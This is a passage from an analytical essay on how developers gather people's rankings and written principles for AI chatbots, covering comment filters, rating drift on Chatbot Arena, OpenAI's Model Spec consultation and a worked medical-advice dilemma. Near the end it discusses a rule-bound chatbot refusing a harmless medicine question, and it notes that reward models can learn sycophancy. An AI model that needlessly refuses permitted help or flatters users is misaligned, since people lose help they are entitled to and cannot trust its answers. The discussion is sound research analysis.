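Only the 9.7-point gain in precision and the two large gains in recall are statistically significant. Accuracy is a poor guide because participants wanted to keep 65 of the 100 comments on average, so a filter that removed nothing would have been 65% accurate. On these averages, prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments per hundred than rules did. Since accuracy was the same, they must also have removed about eight more that the participant wanted to keep. Some participants would welcome this trade-off. One said missing an extra post was far better than seeing what she had tried to block, while another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

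Some repairs were easy because participants could see which phrase or prompt had removed a comment. If a rule had missed a misspelling or a synonym, they added it. They had much more trouble when the same word was harmless in one comment and hostile in another. One participant couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" and "kill". Some replaced the general descriptions in their prompts with lists of banned words, and others pasted in comments that the filter had misclassified. GPT-4 sometimes let through a comment even when the prompt gave it as an example of what to remove.

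Most revisions broadened the filters. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment rather than narrow existing ones, which many found harder. With both rules and prompts, recall rose over the 15 minutes while precision stalled or fell. A newer model than the 2023 version of GPT-4 might follow fine distinctions better, but participants also struggled to put those distinctions into words, as did people who wrote instructions for choosing lotteries.

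While building their filters, participants looked at an average of another 127 comments with rules, 133 with labelling and 53 with prompting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the participants' criteria. If so, a filter that followed a participant's new criteria would score lower against her earlier judgments. The researchers could have checked for this by asking participants to judge the same 100 comments again at the end.

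### An insult, a joke and an exception

The comments in this example are invented, but participants could write rules like these. Someone wants to remove insults, so she bans the word "idiot". The rule works until it removes a friend's teasing comment about her birthday, so she adds an exception for comments that contain "lol".

| Comment | What she wants | First rule | With the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
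| "Only an idiot would vote for this" | Remove | Removed | Removed |
| "Go back to school, idiot lol" | Remove | Removed | Kept |
| "Thanks for covering this" | Keep | Kept | Kept |
| "You idiot, you forgot my birthday lol" | Keep | Removed | Kept |

If she checks only the joke, the exception seems to work. But the filter now keeps the second comment, a real insult that it used to remove, so it still gets three out of four right. She will notice the new mistake only if she runs the new rule on the comments she has already judged.

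Whether the exception is worth having depends on how common each kind of comment is. If 20 friendly jokes and 60 real insults in 1,000 comments contain both "idiot" and "lol", the exception keeps the 20 jokes but also lets the 60 insults through. She should want this only if losing a joke bothers her more than three times as much as seeing an insult.

She could instead limit the exception to comments that contain both "lol" and "birthday". That gets all four comments right but will fail on the next joke about something else, so she also has to test the rule on new comments. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for scoring text with language models, similarly argues that rules written from examples have to work together on every input, including the awkward ones, not just on the examples that prompted them.

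A prompt such as "remove insults, but keep jokes between friends" avoids the crude test for "lol", but GPT-4 would still have to guess from a single comment whether two people were friends. She also can't tell from reading a revised sentence how a model will apply it. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking edits to a model's grading criteria left its benchmark performance intact but cut its accuracy on the intended task by up to 27.9%. Edits can also have too little effect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of grading criteria for health advice, but the model reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases in one set of answers and 32.2% in another. This may be partly because a small language model wrote the reversed criteria.

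When she rereads the second comment, she may also decide that it was harmless banter and change her verdict to "Keep". The filter then matches her verdicts on all four comments. Perhaps she has understood her own view better, or perhaps she has excused the filter's mistake. Judging a sample of old comments again, without seeing the filter's decisions or her earlier verdicts, would help her tell which.

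### Discovery, drift or concession

The two developers who stopped insisting on proper nouns may have found that the rule was too strict because some useful entities aren't proper nouns. Their standards may instead have drifted as they read more lists, or they may have given up on the rule because GPT-3.5 kept breaking it. A developer who gave up on the rule because of the model's failures should restore it when a better model is available, but one who found that the rule was wrong should not.

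Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't distinguish these reasons, but asking people to choose between two outputs could help. Suppose each developer had seen two equally useful lists, one with only proper nouns and one with mostly proper nouns. Anyone who picked the first would have lowered the standard for an acceptable list without changing which list they preferred. Anyone who picked the second, or had no preference, would probably have discovered that the rule didn't matter. Shankar and colleagues collected no such comparisons.

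In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a model's answers, then rated them again after acting on the advice. They often revised their first ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. They may have discovered something about the answers rather than about their criteria. For example, someone who follows a recipe and ruins dinner can give the recipe a lower accuracy rating without changing what she means by "accurate".

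The best evidence on changing standards comes from people who gave both kinds of verdict at once. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena write a question, see answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose developers had not changed them during that time.

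They assume that a voter rejects both answers when

max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*

where *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are the quality she sees in the two answers and *r* is the lowest quality she accepts. Suppose that the answers are worth 6 and 4 to her. She votes for the first if *r* is 5 and rejects both if *r* is 7, although she thinks the first is better either way.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and by 1.91 points a month in 2024, against an overall average of 17.1%. Among people who voted for one of the answers in 2024, the share choosing the stronger model's answer stayed at about two thirds. People became less willing to accept either answer, but their preferences between the models were stable. A developer who collected only pairwise choices would have missed the growing dissatisfaction, while one who collected only approvals might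 have concluded that the models were getting worse.

A change in who voted can't explain the whole trend, because the trend also appears when Chen and colleagues compare each voter with herself (1.90 points a month). They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Voters wrote new questions each time, and these may have become harder, but the trend persisted for easy questions in English (1.30 points a month) and after the researchers adjusted for topic and difficulty. Their data didn't include the text of the questions, so they may have missed subtler changes in them.

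The researchers think that people's standards followed the progress of AI models in general. The developers in the EvalGen study relaxed a rule while reading a weak model's output, and Arena voters became stricter as better models appeared, so both groups may have been adjusting to what they had come to expect. But standards on Arena seem to have moved slowly, since seeing a stronger model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next. The EvalGen developers changed their criteria within 40 minutes, so slow drift is a less likely explanation for them than discovery or concession.

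Standards can also become more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same people rated research ideas in two waves. One idea appeared in both waves, and they rated it higher the second time. The researchers had tuned a system to the first wave of ratings, and its new ideas seemed to score better in the second, but the improvement vanished once the researchers corrected for the drift. One repeated idea is a weak basis for this correction, since familiarity alone may make people like an idea more.

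Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in voters' harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it from the votes on the model they were studying. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A developer could do something similar by keeping a fixed set of old outputs, preferably a large one, and asking people to judge them again alongside the new ones.

If people reject more of the old outputs than before, they have become harder to please. They may demand more, or they may now notice flaws they used to overlook, and Chen and colleagues count both as becoming pickier. The difference matters to someone revising a rule, because a person who has learned to spot a false claim in an old answer has a good reason to reject it now and may not need to change her rule. To tell the two apart, the developer could ask people what is wrong with the answers they used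 to accept and check whether those flaws are really there.

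## Public principles and rankings of chatbot answers

The supervisor, the food volunteers and the developers who graded lists had all written or accepted the rules they worked with. People who rank a public chatbot's answers have usually had no part in writing its principles, so someone who prefers an answer that violates one of them isn't breaking her own rule. The company can't tell from her ranking alone whether she disagrees with the principle or accepts it but didn't notice that it applied.

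Testing whether people's choices follow their own principles requires collecting both, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked the public for only one. In 2023, Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) reports that participants proposed principles and then voted on a selection of them. Because participants gave only principles and votes, the exercise couldn't show whether they would have liked the answers those principles produce. OpenAI later collected rankings of answers from the public and compared them with principles the company had written.

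### What OpenAI's participants ranked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI wanted to know whether participants' preferences agreed with its written specification, the Model Spec. Participants had to be able to read English but were not required to read the Spec.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces one that asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini and allowed explicit language. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI had generated three to represent different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings, scored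 criteria OpenAI had prepared and wrote their own.

OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on principles about honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

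The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, on human preference data, so the model might have ranked the answers much as people do even without the Spec. Having the model rank the same answers without the Spec would show how much of the 80% comes from the principles.

The ranking model also had to interpret the principles. OpenAI cites a sentence in the Spec about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which people could read in several ways that support different rankings. A participant who disagreed with the ranking model may have disagreed with OpenAI's principle or only with the model's interpretation of it.

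OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In one, a model read people's rankings and reasons, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Another weakness of the automated method is that it treats closer agreement with the rankings as an improvement, so it will recommend changing a principle even if the principle is right and people overlooked the reason for it.

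### Which disagreements changed the Spec

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and adopted some of them. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one change concerned political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the new wording and keeps the ban on helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, which neither developers nor users can override.

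OpenAI turned down a more far-reaching proposal on the same subject, which would have let the chatbot tailor political content to particular audiences. Many participants had favoured it, but OpenAI judged the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting too great. It deferred a third proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, because it wanted to develop safeguards first. A large share of participants supported this proposal, and it fitted OpenAI's own earlier intentions. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of all three decisions.

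In these three cases, OpenAI made a change in response to the public's rankings only where they favored a clearer statement of something it already allowed. The company had warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

OpenAI has a serious reason for refusing tailored political content, as an example in the *Model Spec* shows. A 41-year-old father of two daughters tells the chatbot that he is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks it to change his mind. OpenAI wants the chatbot to give him neutral information and general arguments for the other candidate, but no argument built around his circumstances. If the chatbot did tailor its arguments, a campaign worker could pose as the kind of voter he wanted to manipulate and then use what it wrote. Someone who ranks answers to this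 prompt may well prefer the personal one, because the man has asked to be challenged and nothing she can see suggests that he might be somebody else.

A company could defend almost any rule by appealing to harms that participants didn't see. OpenAI could test its explanation by telling participants about the impersonation problem and asking them to rank the answers again. If most still wanted tailored content, missing information would no longer explain the disagreement, and the company would have to defend the rule on its own judgement.

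OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that these may not match what people meant. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI asked around 1,000 people to review both proposed rules and the model's behaviour, which comes closer to getting both kinds of input from the same people. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from the public for judging answers to contested prompts, and found that scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that were not used to derive the scores. Such criteria help explain why a crowd preferred an answer, but they are written for one prompt, whereas a stated rule has to work across many.

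### Deriving principles from people's reasons

People can easily infer the wrong principle from a choice. Bell and colleagues show this with a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer said it didn't speak that language and asked the user to rephrase the message in English. The other, which was longer, asked what "flurk" and "glooben" meant. An annotator preferred the second answer and wrote that the first sounded dismissive. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude that people want more detail.

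Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model guess which principles could explain people's pairwise choices, then keeps the ones that best predict those choices. Bell and colleagues extended this method with two kinds of written input. They derived five principles from the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and five more from PRISM, a survey in which people described the values they wanted AI to follow in any task. Because the survey was separate from HelpSteer2, a conflict between a survey principle and an annotator's choice is between different people.

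For the first five principles, a language model rewrote each reason as one or more general principles, software grouped similar ones, and the model summarised each group. Bell and colleagues then tested how well each summary predicted the annotators' choices, using the score

correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

The score divides the number of comparisons a principle gets right by the number of relevant comparisons plus 9, which lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. In an invented example, a principle that is right in 8 of 10 relevant comparisons scores 8/19, or 42%, while one that is right in 70 of 100 scores 70/109, or 64%. The less accurate principle scores higher because it applies more often. This is sensible for principles about style, but it works against a safety principle that matters in only a few conversations.

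The survey was meant to supply such principles. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey statements but only 0.7% of the reasons people gave for their choices. For words related to safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%. Directness was more common in the reasons than in the statements. Bell and colleagues explain that when a model already behaves well, people comparing its answers have little occasion to mention the behaviour it avoids. A principle can therefore be missing from people's choices because the model follows it.

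To test the result, Bell and colleagues asked 51 new participants to compare the ten principles, which they call "grounded", with ten that Inverse Constitutional AI had produced from the same HelpSteer2 choices without the reasons.

| | Favoured the grounded list | Favoured the other list | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preference for governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
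| Acceptable to people with different values | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Principles consistent with one another | 25 | 9 | 16 |

Bell and colleagues report that the grounded list won between 71% and 96% of the time, excluding ties. On the last two questions, only about half the participants rated it higher.

When another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, without seeing either list as a whole, the preference disappeared. They were about equally willing to accept principles from either list, for themselves and for the country. The only significant difference was in fairness, where the previously less preferred list scored higher (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5).

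Bell and colleagues conclude that how principles fit together affects whether people approve of them. A simpler explanation is that people can notice what a list leaves out only when they see all of it. A principle about clear writing is reasonable on its own, but ten principles mostly about style might seem a poor way to govern a chatbot. The reasons participants gave fit this explanation, as all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list.

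Unlike the other list, the grounded list used both annotators' reasons and the survey. The themes that people praised were much more common in the survey, so it is unclear whether the reasons improved the list. A third list, based on choices and reasons without the survey, would show what the reasons add.

Participants also judged only the lists, not the answers a chatbot trained on them would give. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They read the answers themselves to avoid exposing participants to harmful material, and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model with the grounded list and 37% of those from the other model. People who endorsed the grounded list might still dislike some of the answers it leads to, especially refusals. Bell and colleagues say developers should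 treat their lists as candidates and check them with the people concerned before using them.

### Whether an answer records a preference

OpenAI and Bell and colleagues look for the principles behind people's choices, but there may be no settled preference there to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check this before they decide how to combine people's answers. They draw on the research on constructed preferences and on older surveys in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers on some issues. They distinguish four kinds of response from annotators:

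- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers because the task requires it. Researchers should exclude such answers or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information about what matters to the person, but may not hold in another context.
- A measurement artefact comes from the question or the screen, which the researchers should fix.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, and developers can use it for training.

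Researchers can repeat a question, reword it or change the order of the options to check whether an annotator answers consistently. These checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a word. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so their disagreement looks like a conflict of values even though they are answering different questions.

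The evidence comes from two existing datasets, PRISM and a collection of harm ratings called PluriHarms. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

These figures show that a developer's decision about whom to include can change the result, but not that the excluded people had no preferences. Some flips would happen even if annotators were removed at random. Suppose seven annotators split four to three on whether a prompt is harmful. If researchers remove two at random, there is a 29% chance that both come from the four, which flips the majority. The 18.6% should therefore be compared with the rate for random removals of the same size. Random removals should not push ratings steadily in one direction, though, and Ghafouri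 and colleagues report that the inconsistency does have a direction. Even then, the inconsistent annotators may have different values and also find the task harder, in which case excluding them would remove their values along with their mistakes.

Ghafouri and colleagues say the same problem affects the written principles used in constitutional AI. A person who votes for "respect human autonomy" may be forming her view on the spot just as much as one who ranks two answers. This is plausible, and the Ohio experiment gives it some support, since a few participants adopted even the deliberately bad principles. But the figures for flipped verdicts and shifted ratings come from annotators' ratings, so they don't show how often people endorse principles they don't hold.

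In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 Americans ten dilemmas, one for each pair of the values safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. They showed each dilemma twice, with the two options in opposite order, to look for unsettled views. In one dilemma, a user who has had a bad day asks for help writing a resignation letter, although he has little in savings and no other job. The chatbot can either take him through the consequences first or write the letter as he asked.

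People made the same choice both times in 79.3% of cases on average, so they changed their answer on about two of the ten dilemmas. This probably understates how often they were undecided, because someone who picks at random will repeat her choice half the time. If a share *s* of choices were settled and the rest were coin tosses, then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.793

and *s* is about 0.59. On this assumption, people had no settled answer in about 41% of cases, twice as many as the reversals reveal. The figure would be lower if some of the reversals were slips in cases where people had a clear preference.

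The timing suggests that slips don't explain most of the changed answers. A typical answer took about 40 seconds, and participants took 9 seconds longer on the dilemmas where they changed their answer. Dilemmas where more people changed their answers also tended to take longer. Mitic and colleagues interpret this as indifference, but Flanigan and Si's idea of being torn fits at least as well, because someone who doesn't care has little reason to deliberate. Letting participants abstain and asking them why would help distinguish the two.

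Participants in this study wrote no rules. Mitic and colleagues inferred each person's values from their consistent choices, and these inferences depend heavily on how the researchers labelled the options. In the resignation dilemma, taking the user through the consequences counts as helpfulness, and writing the letter counts as autonomy. A participant who chooses the letter because she thinks writing it is most helpful will be recorded as preferring autonomy to helpfulness. Only one dilemma tested this pair of values, so no other answer could correct the mistake.

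For the study's best-known claim about current models, Mitic and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to language models. None of the 23 models in their main analysis put helpfulness or autonomy first, while 37% of participants did. This is good evidence that models and people choose differently in these ten situations, but weaker evidence that they rank the values differently in general.

### Five responses to one conflict

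Suppose a specification contains the principle "do not give medical advice". Late one evening, a woman writes that she took ibuprofen two hours ago, still has a headache and wants to know whether she can also take paracetamol. One answer tells her to ask a pharmacist. The other tells her that most adults can take both, gives the limits on the packets and lists conditions that would make it unsafe. Of 100 people who compare the answers, 80 prefer the second. None of them wrote the principle. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

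The developer can keep the rule, train the model on the rankings, write an exception, rank this principle against others, or go back to the 100 people. These options may lead to the same answer for the woman but different answers for other users. The table adds another woman, who says she takes a blood thinner, and a parent asking how much paracetamol to give a feverish baby.

| | Woman with a headache | Woman on a blood thinner | Parent of a baby |
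|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | Refers her to a pharmacist | Refers her to a pharmacist | Refers the parent to a doctor |
| Follow the rankings | Answers | Unclear, may answer | Unclear, may give a dose |
| Add an exception for adults with no other condition or medicine | Answers | Refers her to a pharmacist | Refers the parent to a doctor |
| Rank preventing serious harm first | Answers | Warns her and refers her | Depends on how serious the risk seems |
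| Return the conflict to the people | Depends on their decision | Depends on their decision | Depends on their decision |

Following the rule makes the chatbot predictable and easy to check, but it leaves the woman without help at an hour when the pharmacy may be closed. It isn't always the safer option either, because read strictly, the rule stops the chatbot from warning the second woman that ibuprofen and a blood thinner together can cause serious bleeding. The argument for keeping the rule is that the 80 people may have overlooked a rare danger. If one user in 1,000 has a condition that makes the advice harmful and doesn't mention it, a participant who judges answers to 20 users has only a 2% chance of seeing such a case, and she wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content rests on a similar argument.

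**Following the rankings** gives most people the answer they prefer, but the developer won't know what the model has learned from them. People may have liked the second answer for its facts, its length or its friendly tone. A model that learns to prefer specific answers to referrals may give the parent a dose that is wrong for the baby's weight. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that models trained to predict people's judgements can pick up quirks of the labelling and biases such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The specification would also still forbid medical advice, so anyone who used it to predict the chatbot's behaviour would be wrong. Developers can also give a model both the specification and the rankings and let it resolve the conflict, but Claude and GPT-5.4 differed in how often they favoured instructions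 over past choices in the lottery experiment.

**An exception** keeps the decision in writing. The developer could let the chatbot explain the packet directions of non-prescription medicines to adults who mention no other condition or medicine. This covers all three users in the table, but the 80 rankings fit an exception for painkillers, for all non-prescription medicines or for any question with a standard answer. The developer has to choose one, then test it on old and new questions, as with the comment filter's exception for "lol". A later user may be pregnant, 16 years old or taking a herbal sleeping pill. If the exception depends on what users disclose, the chatbot will give the wrong answer to someone who forgets to mention her blood thinner.

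Ranking the principles removes the need to write a separate exception for every medicine. Preventing serious harm could come first, giving people the information they ask for second, and leaving medical questions to professionals third. The chatbot would then answer the woman with the headache and warn the one on a blood thinner. For the baby, it would have to judge how serious the risk is. A strict order might let a tiny risk of serious harm outweigh a large benefit. A penalty weight would avoid this, but someone would have to choose its size.

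OpenAI already ranks its instructions, though mainly by authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. If the medical principle were a default, a hospital could switch it off in its own app. That would settle who may change the principle, but not what the chatbot should do when nobody has changed it. OpenAI therefore adds guidance and worked examples for conflicts between principles. For instance, under the Spec the model should be both honest and warm, and OpenAI explains that it should be polite but not tell white lies.

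Any single ranking will also displease many people. In Mitic and colleagues' study, safety was the most common first value, but it came first for only 32.6% of participants. Among those participants, safety's score led the second value's by an average of 0.079, with the five scores adding up to 1. Each choice adds 0.125 for someone with eight consistent choices, so a single different answer could often have put another value first. Offering several models with different rankings would help, but Mitic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a developer with a limited number of models can't both match everyone to the best one available and serve all groups equally well.

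The public could also do the ranking. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans which values a chatbot should follow on divisive prompts and had them vote on which values were wiser. The result seemed fair to 89% of participants. This suggests people can accept a ranking they wouldn't have chosen, though they may feel differently once a chatbot applies it to their own question.

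Showing the conflict to the people who ranked the answers would reveal whether they disagree with the principle or had overlooked it. The developer would first ask whether they endorse the principle, because they didn't write it. Suppose that 60 of the 80 do. Those 60 then go through something like Nielsen and Rehbeck's reconciliation stage, with the questions about the blood thinner and the baby also shown on the screen. If 35 of them add an exception to the principle, 15 switch to the answer that refers the woman to a pharmacist, and 10 change nothing, the developer learns that most of them want a narrower rule and can ask the 35 where they would draw the line.

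This is the slowest and most expensive of the five responses. OpenAI says its process has to handle hundreds of thousands of rankings, so a developer could do this only for conflicts that are common or serious. The order of the questions could also influence the result, so the developer should vary it and ask some people again a few weeks later. People would probably still disagree, and someone at the company would have to decide what to do about the 15 who now prefer the referral and the 20 who preferred it all along. The woman with the headache is waiting for a reply, so the developer has to use one of the other four responses until the results are in.
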